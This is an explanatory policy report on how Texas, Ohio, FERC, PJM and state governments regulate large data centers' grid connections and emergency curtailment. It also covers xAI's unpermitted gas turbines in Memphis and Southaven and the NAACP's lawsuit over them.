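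Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all opposed the Ohio settlement that required data centers to pay for transmission lines whether or not they use them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) says that, under a separate federal plan for PJM's region, technology companies will pay for power and infrastructure "whether they use it or not". AEP Ohio can already enforce that rule for its own wires. If a company cancels a data center near Columbus, the utility can claim the money under their contract or draw on the security the company provided.

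## Texas's power to cut off large data centers in a grid emergency

Texas demands a smaller financial commitment from data centers than Ohio does, but it has more control over them once they are running. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed on June 20, 2025, lets the state's grid operator order large new customers to switch to their backup generators in an emergency. It also requires utilities to have equipment ready to disconnect those customers during controlled blackouts.

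The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves about 90% of the state's demand, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas supervises it. The Senate passed the bill unanimously. Legislators wanted to avoid a repeat of Winter Storm Uri in 2021, when millions of households lost power and at least 246 people died while some industrial sites kept power, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. They also expected demand to grow very fast. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) cites an ERCOT estimate that Texas would add 130 to 150 GW of demand by 2030, compared with a peak of 86 GW in 2024.

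### Connecting to the grid

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* sets connection rules for any new or expanded site whose total demand would exceed 75 MW. The commission may lower that threshold. Some analysts feared that developers would build just below 75 MW, so in autumn 2025 the commission's staff suggested seeking comments from projects above 25 MW. The chairman preferred to keep the threshold at 75 MW while the commission wrote its rules.

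A developer above the threshold must:

- pay the local utility at least $100,000 for an initial study of whether the grid can supply the site
- show that it owns or leases the land, or has another legal interest that the commission accepts
- disclose any similar request in Texas that might lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one
- tell the utility about any backup generators that can supply at least half of the site's demand, which the utility then reports to ERCOT.

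Requiring developers to disclose similar requests should help ERCOT find duplicates within Texas, but a developer choosing between Abilene and Columbus, Ohio, does not have to disclose the Ohio request.

The developer must also make a financial commitment toward the transmission lines it needs. In March 2026 the commission proposed a nonrefundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt, which would have cost a 500 MW campus $25 million. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the commission dropped the fee from the final standards it adopted on September 18. Every applicant, whatever its size, now pays $100,000 for the initial study, according to *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (Novaknown, 2026). A customer can fall 24 months behind schedule before its utility has to report the unused capacity to ERCOT. The utility then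 takes what it is owed from the customer's financial security and returns the rest. AEP Ohio would bill a customer in that position for most of the capacity it had reserved.

### Data centers beside existing power plants

Some developers want to buy electricity directly from a power plant next door. If that plant already supplies the grid, the deal leaves less power for everyone else. Senate Bill 6 therefore requires the commission's approval when a new customer above 75 MW makes such an arrangement with a plant that was operating as a stand-alone generator on September 1, 2025.

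ERCOT has 120 days to study the proposal, and the commission then has 60 days to approve it, refuse it or attach conditions. If the commission misses its deadline, the law treats the proposal as approved. The commission has adopted a final rule for this process, and the Texas Secretary of State has published it.

Crusoe, the company developing the Stargate campus in Abilene, objected that a 180-day review was unfair to projects that had already committed billions of dollars. The law exempts some arrangements, such as those in which the data center's parent company already owned most of the power plant at the start of 2025. The review also does not apply to new power plants, so a developer can avoid it by building one.

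The conditions can limit a data center's power use after it opens. In July 2026 the commission approved an AI data center beside a wind farm but required it to reduce its demand rapidly in grid emergencies, according to *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026).

### What happens in an emergency

Suppose a 500 MW campus connects to the grid in 2027 and has enough generators to run everything. On a very cold night, ERCOT expects to run short of power. The statute provides for these steps:

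1. At least 24 hours ahead, ERCOT can call on large customers that have agreed to reduce their demand in return for payment. They must stay off until the emergency ends or ERCOT can safely let them return. The campus takes part only if it has volunteered.
2. As supplies tighten, ERCOT warns large customers with backup generators that they may have to use them. ERCOT decides how bad conditions must be before it does this, and it can act before or during an energy emergency alert, its formal declaration of a shortage. It must give "reasonable notice", which the statute does not define.
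3. ERCOT uses all the extra supply and demand reductions it can buy in the market, except for services that stabilise the grid's frequency. It may then direct the local utility to make the campus either start its generators or reduce its demand.
4. If there is still too little power, ERCOT orders firm load shed, in which utilities disconnect customers to prevent a wider collapse. The utility can disconnect the campus using equipment that had to be in place before the campus connected. It must coordinate with the campus where feasible, but the statute sets no minimum notice.

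The statute does not set a deadline for a data center to comply with an order. Developers lobbied for 24 hours' notice before ERCOT could cut off their power, but the final law guarantees that notice only for the paid service in the first step.

The power to disconnect customers during firm load shed applies both above and below the 75 MW threshold. It covers only customers that connected after December 31, 2025 at transmission voltage, which large data centers usually use. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* describes all such customers as subject to curtailment unless they are critical. The exceptions are critical natural gas facilities and industrial customers for whom losing power would create a danger on site.

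The Data Center Coalition, the industry group that also opposed Ohio's tariff, worries that data centers serving hospitals, emergency services and banks might not qualify as critical, because the danger from an outage would be elsewhere, not at the data center. In practice, backup generators protect these sites. The statute lets a data center run its generators instead of reducing its demand, and does not require it to turn off its chips when the utility cuts the grid supply. But the statute does not exempt data centers from emissions limits, and a site whose generators can meet only half its demand would have to shut down half its equipment.

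Data centers should lose little computing time to these emergencies. Chris Crosby, the chief executive of Compass Datacenters, welcomed the law and told Inside Climate News that critical situations may last a few hours a year. Even ten hours would be about 0.1% of the year. A company training a model would also save its progress regularly, so an interruption would not erase weeks of work.

### Staying connected during disturbances

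A rule on smaller grid disturbances may cost data centers much more. When the voltage dips briefly, for example because lightning hits a power line, data centers protect their equipment by switching to backup power within milliseconds. If several very large ones do this together, the grid suddenly has more generation than demand, which can make other data centers and power plants disconnect too. Ricardo de Azevedo, chief technology officer of ON.energy, which sells equipment to prevent this, said that losing 2.6 GW at once in West Texas could take down the whole region.

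On July 9, 2026, the commission voted 5–0 to require data centers and cryptocurrency miners to stay connected through such disturbances. Webb (2026), in *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*, reports that the rule covers any facility that received ERCOT's approval to start drawing power on or after November 15, 2025. Facilities that fail to stay connected could be ordered to disconnect from the grid.

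The Texas Blockchain Council, which represents miners and opposes the rule, estimates that compliance will cost its members $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt. If data centers faced the same cost, it would equal 10% to 20% of the Saline Township project's cost per megawatt. The estimate may be high, but even a fraction of it would matter more to a developer than a few hours of emergency cuts.

Data centers and other large industrial users also argued that ERCOT has no authority to regulate retail customers. The Data Center Coalition said the commission should have set the requirements itself. Katie Coleman, a lawyer for large industrial users, called the decision a "dangerous precedent" and said they would sue if ERCOT imposed similar rules on them. Floyd Walker, a member of the commission's staff, replied that rules for a data center's electrical equipment are like rules for home wiring,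 which affect homeowners but do not regulate them. The analogy is reasonable for equipment that affects the grid, but it would not justify rules about what the computers do.

### Which rules are final

By late 2026 Texas had finished most of its rules for connecting large data centers to the grid, but not its rules for emergencies. In September ERCOT was still consulting on how it would order data centers to switch to their own generators, and the consultation included a proposed "Large Load Curtailment Manager". Slides from the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) listed the paid service and the disconnection protocols as unfinished in October 2025. The commission does not appear to have adopted final rules for either since then.

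| Rule | Whom it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Connection standards | New or expanded sites above 75 MW | Final |
| Review of deals with existing power plants | New customers above 75 MW | Final |
| Staying connected during disturbances | Data centers and miners approved to draw power since November 15, 2025 | Final |
| Orders to use backup generators | New or expanded sites above 75 MW that have backup for at least half their demand | Draft |
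| Disconnection during firm load shed | Non-critical customers connected at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025 | Required by statute, apparently without a final rule |
| Paid demand reductions | Volunteers of at least 75 MW | Required by statute, apparently without a final rule |

ERCOT does not appear to have used the emergency powers on any data center yet. The disconnection provision does not cover data centers that connected before 2026 unless a later expansion brings them under it, so the state's control will grow mainly as new sites open.

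### Why Texas has more control than other states

ERCOT's grid lies entirely within Texas and has only limited links to neighboring grids, so most Texas power sales fall outside the wholesale authority of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The Texas commission therefore supervises both the utilities that serve data centers and the grid operator. In Ohio, the state commission could set retail terms for AEP Ohio's customers, but FERC regulates the grid operator, PJM.

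ERCOT needs only the state's approval for new rules, while the grid operators that FERC regulates need FERC's. Texas can therefore change several parts of the system together. In June 2026 the state's utility commission approved a plan for ERCOT to study large projects in batches instead of one at a time, according to Utility Dive. Texas can also require customers to accept emergency power cuts as a condition of connecting, whereas new federal tariffs mostly offer faster connections to customers who volunteer to be flexible.

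Federal reliability standards apply to the Texas grid, and the US energy secretary can issue emergency orders to ERCOT. But the federal government cannot use FERC's ordinary authority over wholesale markets to replace Texas's rules with its own.

### Could Texas use the switch to influence AI?

The statute would not let Texas cut off a data center because of what it computes. ERCOT can order a campus to switch to its own generators only after using the services available in the market, and the disconnection provision applies only during firm load shed. An official who wanted to punish a company for training a particular model would have to wait for a real shortage or invent one, which would be hard to hide because power companies and traders watch ERCOT's grid closely.

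This authority is easier to abuse in a real emergency, because the statute does not say which large customers a utility should disconnect first. A utility under political pressure could start with a company that officials disliked. But the company could run its own generators, and the outage would probably end within hours. If the utility kept disconnecting the same company first, the company would have good evidence for a complaint to the commission or a lawsuit.

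The equipment is also badly suited to controlling AI because ERCOT, like a zoning board, cannot tell what a site's chips are computing. The state could threaten to cut off power to a whole campus to stop one activity, but it would need another way to find out whether that activity had stopped.

The legislature could pass another law that sets conditions on the AI work data centers do and makes disconnection the penalty for violations. The rule on grid disturbances already uses disconnection to enforce a technical standard, even when there is no power shortage. A law about AI would be much easier to challenge, particularly if it punished a company for its models' output, and Congress could override it.

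### Abbott's pause on new connections

Texas has used its control over new grid connections far more aggressively than its emergency powers. On August 3, 2026, Governor Abbott ordered the commission and ERCOT to audit every data center seeking to connect before any could move forward. *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold* (Webb, 2026) called this a "striking reversal" by a governor who was up for re-election that November.

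ERCOT had 474 GW of connection requests, up from 189 GW in autumn 2025, and about 90% of them came from data centers. The record for peak demand on its grid is 91.1 GW. Many of these projects will never be built, for the same reasons as in New York and Ohio. The governor's audit concentrates on 250 to 300 projects that would draw about 200 GW. The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center load, about four times all the large requests in New York's queue, and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*), but the results do not appear to be public yet.

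The audit covers much more than grid reliability. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) lists questions about tax breaks, water, cooling, noise and who owns each project. It also says that Texas will deny a connection to any project that fails to meet the requirements of the commission, ERCOT and state law. It does not say that a bad answer about noise, for example, would be enough to deny a connection.

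A developer refused on those grounds would have a strong argument. Senate Bill 6 tells the commission to write connection standards that support business, limit the cost of unused equipment and keep the grid reliable. Water use and noise have little to do with any of these. The commission and ERCOT had asked for more authority over data centers the week before the audit order (Weber, 2026, *Texas energy agencies want more authority over data centers*), which suggests that they saw limits in existing law. If the legislature agrees, Texas could require much more of data centers before they connect. Developers who have not yet signed a tenant or bought equipment could still go to another state, but those with a campus already on ERCOT's grid would find it much harder to leave.

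## The federal and state contest over grid connections in PJM

PJM's grid covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, so no single state can supervise PJM as Texas supervises its own grid operator. FERC regulates PJM's tariff instead. Since October 2025, the US energy secretary, FERC, PJM and the governors have been contesting who sets the terms for connecting data centers to that grid. So far FERC has claimed control over how transmission providers study a data center's request to connect, but it has left the states most of their grounds for refusing one.

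The outcome affects a large share of the country's planned computing. PJM forecast that its peak demand would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). PJM has since lowered the 2030 figure by less than 1 GW.

### The energy secretary's proposal

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to standardize the procedures and agreements for connecting large loads to the interstate transmission system, including data centers that share a grid connection with a power plant. Wright also wanted engineers to study data centers and power plants together, because a data center and a new plant may need fewer new lines if they are built near each other.

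Wright could not impose any of this himself. The law that created the Energy Department lets the secretary propose a rule to FERC. FERC's five commissioners must consider the proposal, but they make the final decision.

Wright's legal argument started from FERC's undisputed duty to keep wholesale power rates just and reasonable. According to the law firm White & Case, he argued that when data centers connect directly to interstate transmission lines, only minimum federal terms for the connection can keep those rates reasonable across the country. He said such terms would not infringe the states' authority over retail sales or the siting of power plants. FERC had historically avoided setting such terms for customers.

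State regulators opposed the idea. They had traditionally handled these connections, as E&E News' *FERC presses on with closely watched data center rulemaking* reports, and control over connections gives a state bargaining power. Ohio's commission, for example, requires new data centers near Columbus to agree to years of minimum payments before AEP Ohio will connect them. If a federal agreement had entitled developers to connect, Ohio could still have set retail prices, but it would have had less power to require those payments.

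The states' position is weakest where a data center's costs cross state lines. PJM charges customers in several states for some of the new lines it plans. Buckeye Power, an Ohio electricity cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of growth in the Virginia utility Dominion's area, largely from data centers, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. Ohio cannot use its tariff to make a data center in Virginia pay its share. This is a good argument for federal rules on who pays for transmission, but a weaker one for federal control over how each data center connects.

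### Data centers beside power plants

FERC first settled a narrower dispute, over co-location. Some developers want to build beside a power plant and take electricity from it before it reaches the grid. PJM's tariff did not make clear what terms applied, and transmission owners varied in how they treated developers. FERC's *Order On Show Cause Proceeding Directing Compliance Filings* (2025), issued on December 18, required PJM to write specific terms.

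Suppose a 500 MW campus gets 400 MW from the plant next door and needs the grid for the other 100 MW. Foley's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* describes four kinds of transmission service it could take:

- **Network service**, the existing option, would bill the campus for its full 500 MW of demand.
- **Interim service** would let it use the grid, subject to interruption, until the transmission owner finished the upgrades needed for network service.
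- **Firm contract demand** would reserve 100 MW. PJM would plan for and buy generating capacity for that amount only, and the campus would pay a penalty for exceeding it.
- **Non-firm contract demand** would let it draw power from the grid without a guarantee that the grid could always supply it.

The three new services could bring computing capacity online sooner, because a developer that accepts some interruptions may not have to wait for new lines. They also make spare land near a large power plant more attractive as a site.

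Several parties argued that state commissions should regulate parts of the co-location of data centers with power plants in PJM, since a data center is a retail customer and might not connect directly to the interstate grid. FERC disagreed because the power plant does connect to that grid and FERC regulates that connection, according to JD Supra's *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*. But FERC left the states in charge of dividing the resulting costs among retail customers, according to Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM* (2026). In June 2026, FERC revised parts of the decision and approved some of the terms for the new services, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026).

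### The six orders of June 18, 2026

FERC responded to Wright's broader proposal on the same day in June by sending separate orders to six grid operators rather than writing a national rule. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) lists them as PJM, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which covers much of the Great Plains, and the operators for California, New England, New York and the Midcontinent region. Much of the Southeast and West has no such operator, so the orders do not apply to utilities such as Georgia Power.

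FERC preliminarily found that PJM's tariff appeared unjust and unreasonable because it lacked clear rules for large loads. PJM and its transmission owners had 60 days to defend the tariff or explain how they would fix it. They could also ask for up to 90 more days to prepare their own proposal, which FERC strongly encouraged.

PJM had good reason to write its own proposal, because FERC generally has to accept a grid operator's voluntary proposal if it is reasonable, even if the commissioners would have preferred something else. But if FERC proves that the existing tariff is unlawful, it can write the replacement itself. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would do so if the operators failed, adding "I say this not as a threat, but as a statement of duty" (Howland (2026), in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*). Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell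 Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, concluded that FERC had done less than the administration wanted but had put the operators on a "short leash".

FERC suggested defining a "large load" as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site that draws 50 MW or more at its peak, connects above 69 kilovolts and does not share a connection with a power plant. The voltage test leaves out customers on lower-voltage local lines, which states regulate. Under this definition, a 30 MW data center near Columbus would fall outside the federal rules but still have to comply with Ohio's tariff. PJM could propose a different definition.

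FERC wanted PJM or the transmission owner to study each request within 60 to 90 days of receiving it, which is the most important number for developers. It also wanted them to accept applications at any time instead of in batches. To discourage speculative requests, FERC suggested a nonrefundable fee and financial commitments that rise as the study progresses. Developers would also have to disclose similar pending requests, much as Texas requires.

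Two other suggestions could shorten the wait for new equipment. One would require engineers to consider devices and better cables that add capacity to existing lines, often within one to three years. The other would require them to account for a customer's willingness to use less power when the grid is strained, which might make some upgrades unnecessary.

FERC took many of these ideas from SPP, whose rules for large loads it had approved in January. SPP's grid operators must be able to disconnect a large load remotely, and the load cannot change its demand by more than 20 MW a minute unless told otherwise. A 500 MW campus would need at least 25 minutes to go from zero to full power. On June 5, FERC also approved a service that lets customers in SPP's region connect before enough power plants or lines are ready, with interruptible power for up to seven years.

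### Where federal authority stops

Six paragraphs of the PJM order, numbered 44 to 49, set out the division between FERC and the states. The federal claim depends on a chain of reasoning:

1. The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and over practices that directly affect its rates.
2. When a large customer wants power, a study determines whether the grid can deliver it and what new equipment that would take.
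3. The cost of that equipment goes into transmission rates.
4. The study therefore directly affects the rates, and FERC has exclusive authority to make sure that it is fair.

The argument seems sound. In *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016), the Supreme Court approved a test that lets FERC regulate practices that "directly affect" wholesale rates, and a study that determines which lines a utility builds would very likely pass a similar test for transmission. But the reasoning supports FERC's authority over the study, not over everything that happens to a data center afterwards.

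FERC also defined its claim in terms of the buyer of transmission service, which is usually the utility and not the data center. A data center can buy that service itself only if state law requires the utility to offer it separately from electricity, or if the utility chooses to. A state can therefore limit how many data centers deal directly with the federal tariff by not requiring utilities to offer the service separately.

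The order names three matters that states will continue to regulate: the terms of retail sales to large loads, which companies may make those sales, and the siting and construction of the project itself. Together with the December order and the existing law, it produces this division:

| Decision | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| How and how quickly transmission providers study a large load | FERC |
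| Rates for interstate transmission | FERC |
| How a utility divides transmission costs among its retail customers | States |
| Price and other terms of retail electricity | States |
| Which companies may sell to the data center | States |
| Where the data center goes and whether its owner may build it | States and local governments |
| Where power plants and new transmission lines go | Mostly states |
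| Other terms of the data center's connection | FERC did not decide |

The last row matters most for Wright's theory. FERC said it "need not comprehensively address" its jurisdiction over other aspects of adding large loads, so it neither adopted the theory nor rejected it. It left open whether it could write the agreement for the physical connection between a utility and a data center, and whether it could order a utility to connect a customer that the state wanted to keep out, so a later commission could still claim either power.

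FERC also said little about who pays for grid upgrades. It asked PJM for clearer information about their cost and for standard agreements to recover it. Ratepayer advocates from five states objected that this did not address how PJM divides the cost among its customers, as Howland reported in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026).

FERC can regulate data centers more directly through its authority over grid reliability. In July 2026 it ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes technical standards for the grid, to address the risks from large computing sites. In response, NERC asked FERC in October to let it register the sites' owners and operators, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*, a law firm's digest. Registration is usually the first step towards making a company comply with NERC's standards,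 and it would not depend on who sells the data center its electricity.

### What the governors got from PJM

States also have some influence over PJM that does not depend on their legal authority. On January 16, 2026, the governors of all 13 states met with the White House's National Energy Dominance Council and issued a Statement of Principles on PJM. They wanted PJM to:

- hold a special auction by September to buy power from new plants, with prices guaranteed for 15 years
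- charge the cost to electricity suppliers whose new data centers had neither arranged their own new capacity nor agreed to curtailment
- extend limits on the price of capacity for two more annual auctions
- improve its demand forecasts, speed up studies of new power plants and reform its capacity market.

The governors were worried about shortages as well as prices. PJM holds auctions to buy capacity, which is a power plant's promise to be available when PJM needs it, in advance. The auction for the year starting in June 2027 fell 6.6 GW short of what PJM considers necessary for reliable supply, according to FERC's order on new power plants (2026).

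The governors succeeded most clearly on price. PJM's board published its own plan on the same day, but only asked for comments on whether to extend the price limits. PJM then proposed the extension, and FERC accepted it in April. Energy Central gives the limits as $175 to $325 per megawatt-day. At the upper limit, 500 MW of capacity costs about $59 million a year. The upper limit protects households from a price spike, but it also protects data centers and may weaken the incentive to build the power plants PJM needs.

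PJM also obtained a faster review process for new power plants, citing the governors' concerns in its request. It will consider up to ten projects a year for two years, each of at least 250 MW and able to open within three years (Howland (2026), in *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*). If developers built the maximum of twenty plants, they would add at least 5 GW, somewhat less than the auction shortfall.

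The special auction has gone much less well. PJM planned to start taking offers on September 30, but on September 29 FERC suspended the plan for five months, mainly to examine who would pay, what security electricity suppliers would have to provide and when transmission owners could opt out. PJM postponed the auction, as Howland reported in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (2026). By November, after utilities lowered their forecasts of large loads, analysts at Jefferies thought PJM might buy as little as 630 MW, down from a target of 6,800 MW (Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). That would supply little more than one 500 MW campus.

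The governors' demand that data centers bear the cost therefore remains unmet, though the federal executive branch supports much of it. In a rare FERC filing in October, the Energy Department pressed PJM to track whether each project opens, shrinks or disappears. The department said this could help assign the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible for it (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

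The effect of the governors' joint action is unclear because PJM's board had already planned a special auction and a faster process for power plants, and the White House also supported the governors. They asked mostly for more electricity at a lower price, which developers want too. They have not shown that the same pressure would work if they asked PJM to slow data centers down.

### The plan to cut off new data centers first

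PJM cannot refuse data centers just because it expects to run short of power. Its independent market monitor asked FERC to recognise that PJM had this authority, arguing that reliable service requires enough generation as well as enough wires. FERC denied the request on March 23, 2026. According to RTO Insider, FERC reasoned that reliability standards require PJM to identify a capacity shortage but not to solve it. FERC acknowledged that the monitor had raised important issues but said the complaint did not meet the legal requirements.

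PJM then proposed to connect new data centers but give them lower priority for power. Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* describes the plan as applying to new data centers of 50 MW or more, unless they brought enough new generating capacity. Those subject to the plan could still connect, but PJM would cut their power before other customers' in a shortage. PJM called this Interim Resource Adequacy Service.

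On October 9, FERC accepted PJM's definition of a large load and a registry of such customers but rejected the interim service and the rules for data centers that bring their own capacity. According to Troutman Energy Report, FERC rejected these parts because they appeared to lie outside its jurisdiction or because PJM had not shown that they were reasonable and free of undue discrimination. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, likewise reports that the curtailment plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory.

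FERC's commissioners wrote that the Federal Power Act "leaves to the states alone 'any other sale'", most notably retail sales, according to a report from The Hill that the Society of Environmental Journalists quotes in *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). PJM's plan raised a jurisdictional problem because it would have decided which retail customers received electricity during a shortage, which is close to setting the terms of a retail sale.

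The discrimination problem is that the rule would have treated two identical new data centers differently if only one had arranged for a new power plant. A data center that opened before the rule would have kept its normal priority without arranging for one. PJM could argue that the customers who cause a shortage should bear the risk, but an older data center drawing 500 MW on a cold night contributes as much to a shortage as a new one drawing the same amount.

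FERC had approved SPP's interruptible service four months earlier, but that case was probably different. SPP offers a transmission service, which FERC regulates, and customers can choose it as a way to connect early. PJM's plan mostly concerned the supply of electricity itself.

The decision leaves the question largely to the states, which could require their own utilities to curtail data centers first. Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) also attributes the rejection mostly to the plan's effect on state authority. However, a state acting alone might benefit little. If Ohio made its data centers switch off during a PJM-wide shortage and Virginia did not, the power Ohio saved would partly help keep Virginia's data centers running. Ohio would also become a less attractive place to build. The governors would probably have to agree on a common rule to avoid this.

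The energy secretary can act in an emergency. On January 26, 2026, during an extreme cold spell, Wright authorised PJM to direct data centers and other large facilities to start their backup generators, according to Bloomberg Government's *Top US Grid Gets OK to Divert Data Center Power to Households* (2026). E&E News' *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts* reports that the Energy Department gave PJM similar authority during a heat wave. PJM had to ask for permission each time, whereas Texas has written this power into state law.

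### The November filings and the courts

The grid operators filed their responses to the June orders in mid-November, about when the longest extension FERC had offered would have run out. PJM proposed to study large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators focused on flexible customers, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer cost information.

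PJM's proposal adopts Wright's idea of studying data centers and power plants together, but its studies would take at least four times as long as FERC's 60 to 90 days. A joint study might save time later if it found that a new plant made a planned power line unnecessary, but a developer whose data center needs no new line would only wait longer. FERC does not appear to have ruled on the filings yet, so the faster study is still a federal demand that developers in PJM cannot count on.

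FERC may also have to decide whether the other operators' capacity rules have the same defects as PJM's. A rule that changes which transmission service a customer receives would be easier to defend than one that decides who gets electricity in a shortage.

No appeals court appears to have ruled on this division of authority. A party must ask FERC to reconsider an order before challenging it in court. FERC has already reconsidered its December decision on co-location, so that decision is more suitable for appeal than the June orders, which made only preliminary findings about PJM's tariff. A final order on the November filings would give the states a better chance to contest FERC's claim of authority over studies. Developers might also appeal if they think FERC claimed too little authority.

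### What a state can still refuse

A successful grid study does not give a developer the right to build. If a developer asks to connect a 500 MW campus in a PJM state that doesn't want it, the state can still refuse any state environmental permit whose requirements the project doesn't meet, and the county can refuse to rezone the land. New York's pause on environmental permits likewise still applies, even though the state's grid operator received one of the six June orders.

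Faster grid studies could even make a pause in permitting more effective, because fewer projects would be waiting for the grid anyway. If the study takes three months and the grid has room, the lack of a permit is what keeps the data center from opening.

A state may also block a power plant's owner from selling electricity directly to a data center built beside the plant, because the state decides whether the owner may sell to retail customers. The state could require the data center to buy from the local utility instead, on terms that the utility commission approves. The utility would still have a duty to serve the data center unless the state changed its law.

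States would lose the most leverage where the delay comes from the study process. Before Ohio adopted its tariff, AEP Ohio left data centers near Columbus waiting for 28 months without conducting a new study of the shortage. The June order covers AEP Ohio under its legal name, Ohio Power Company. A 90-day limit would make it much harder for a utility to set requests aside like this, or for a state commission to allow it. AEP Ohio could still have told developers that the lines were full, but it would have had to do so within months and identify what each project needed.

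If the campus needs a new transmission line, the federal deadline does not apply to the state's decision on the route. The developer may be able to avoid needing the line by agreeing to draw less from the grid at peak times and run its own generators. The state would then have no transmission route to reject, and could exercise control only through the land, the environmental permits and the retail contract.

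## xAI's on-site gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

A developer that does not want to wait for a grid connection can build its own power plant. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, did this for two data centers in Memphis, Tennessee. It put the gas turbines for the second one across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where the state let it run them without air permits. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026. A federal judge has since refused requests from xAI and the Justice Department to dismiss the case, but no court appears to have ordered the turbines shut down.

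### How xAI powered its data centers

xAI opened its first Memphis data center, Colossus, in 2024, using turbines mounted on trailers. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports a claim by the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP, that xAI ran at least 35 turbines at the Colossus site without the necessary permits. In July 2025 the Shelby County Health Department, which issues air permits in Memphis, approved 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 MW.

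That summer xAI began installing turbines in Southaven for its second data center, Colossus 2. The number without permits grew quickly:

- **Summer 2025:** xAI started with 18, according to reporting by Mississippi Today that Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) cites.
- **April 2026:** The NAACP counted at least 27, which could generate at least 495 MW, as Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports.
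- **Early May:** The count had reached 33, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*.
- **Mid-May:** The NAACP counted 57, and xAI planned two more, according to *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit*.
- **July:** xAI agreed with Mississippi's environmental agency to remove all 69 of its temporary turbines, Nguyen (2026), in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*, reports.

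The first 27 turbines averaged about 18 MW each. At that size, 69 turbines could generate about 1.3 GW, nearly as much as the Saline Township project in Michigan needs, although the later turbines may differ in size.

The trailers were a stopgap while xAI built a permanent plant. It applied to install 41 permanent turbines with a capacity of about 1.2 GW, and Mississippi granted the permits in March 2026. xAI also added eight converted jet engines to the site (Tom's Hardware, *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines*). The company had powered down 11 of the temporary turbines by the end of August (Bennett, 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*). It expects removing all of them to take a year (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*). If permanent turbines replace the trailers as they leave, xAI will not lose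 any computing capacity.

### How air permits work

A company that generates electricity for its own use makes no retail sale, so the state's utility commission has little to regulate. But its generators are a large source of air pollution, so the company has to deal with the state's air agency instead.

The Justice Department's brief in the case, *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), explains how air pollution is regulated. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on pollutants in outdoor air. Each state writes a plan for staying within those limits, and the EPA must approve it. The plan requires companies to get a permit before they build certain "stationary" sources of pollution, such as power plants. The EPA can enforce the plan itself if the state does not.

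A gas turbine plant generally counts as a major source if it could emit 250 tons or more of a pollutant a year. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines in Southaven could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main ingredient of smog. The owner of a major source must install the best available pollution controls and show that the plant will not make the local air unacceptably worse. The Clean Air Act gives the permitting agency up to a year to decide on a complete permit application. A company that starts without a permit can avoid that wait and may also avoid the cost of the controls.

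xAI's choice of Southaven also changed which government decided whether to permit the turbines. A plant in Memphis would have needed a permit from Shelby County. In Southaven, the decision fell to a Mississippi agency that answers to the state's governor, although the smoke crosses the state line and many of the people who live near the site are in Tennessee.

### Mississippi's exemption

In July 2025 Mississippi's agency told xAI that the turbines would not need permits. According to Stan, the agency considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. Federal rules make a similar allowance for portable engines such as generators on building sites.

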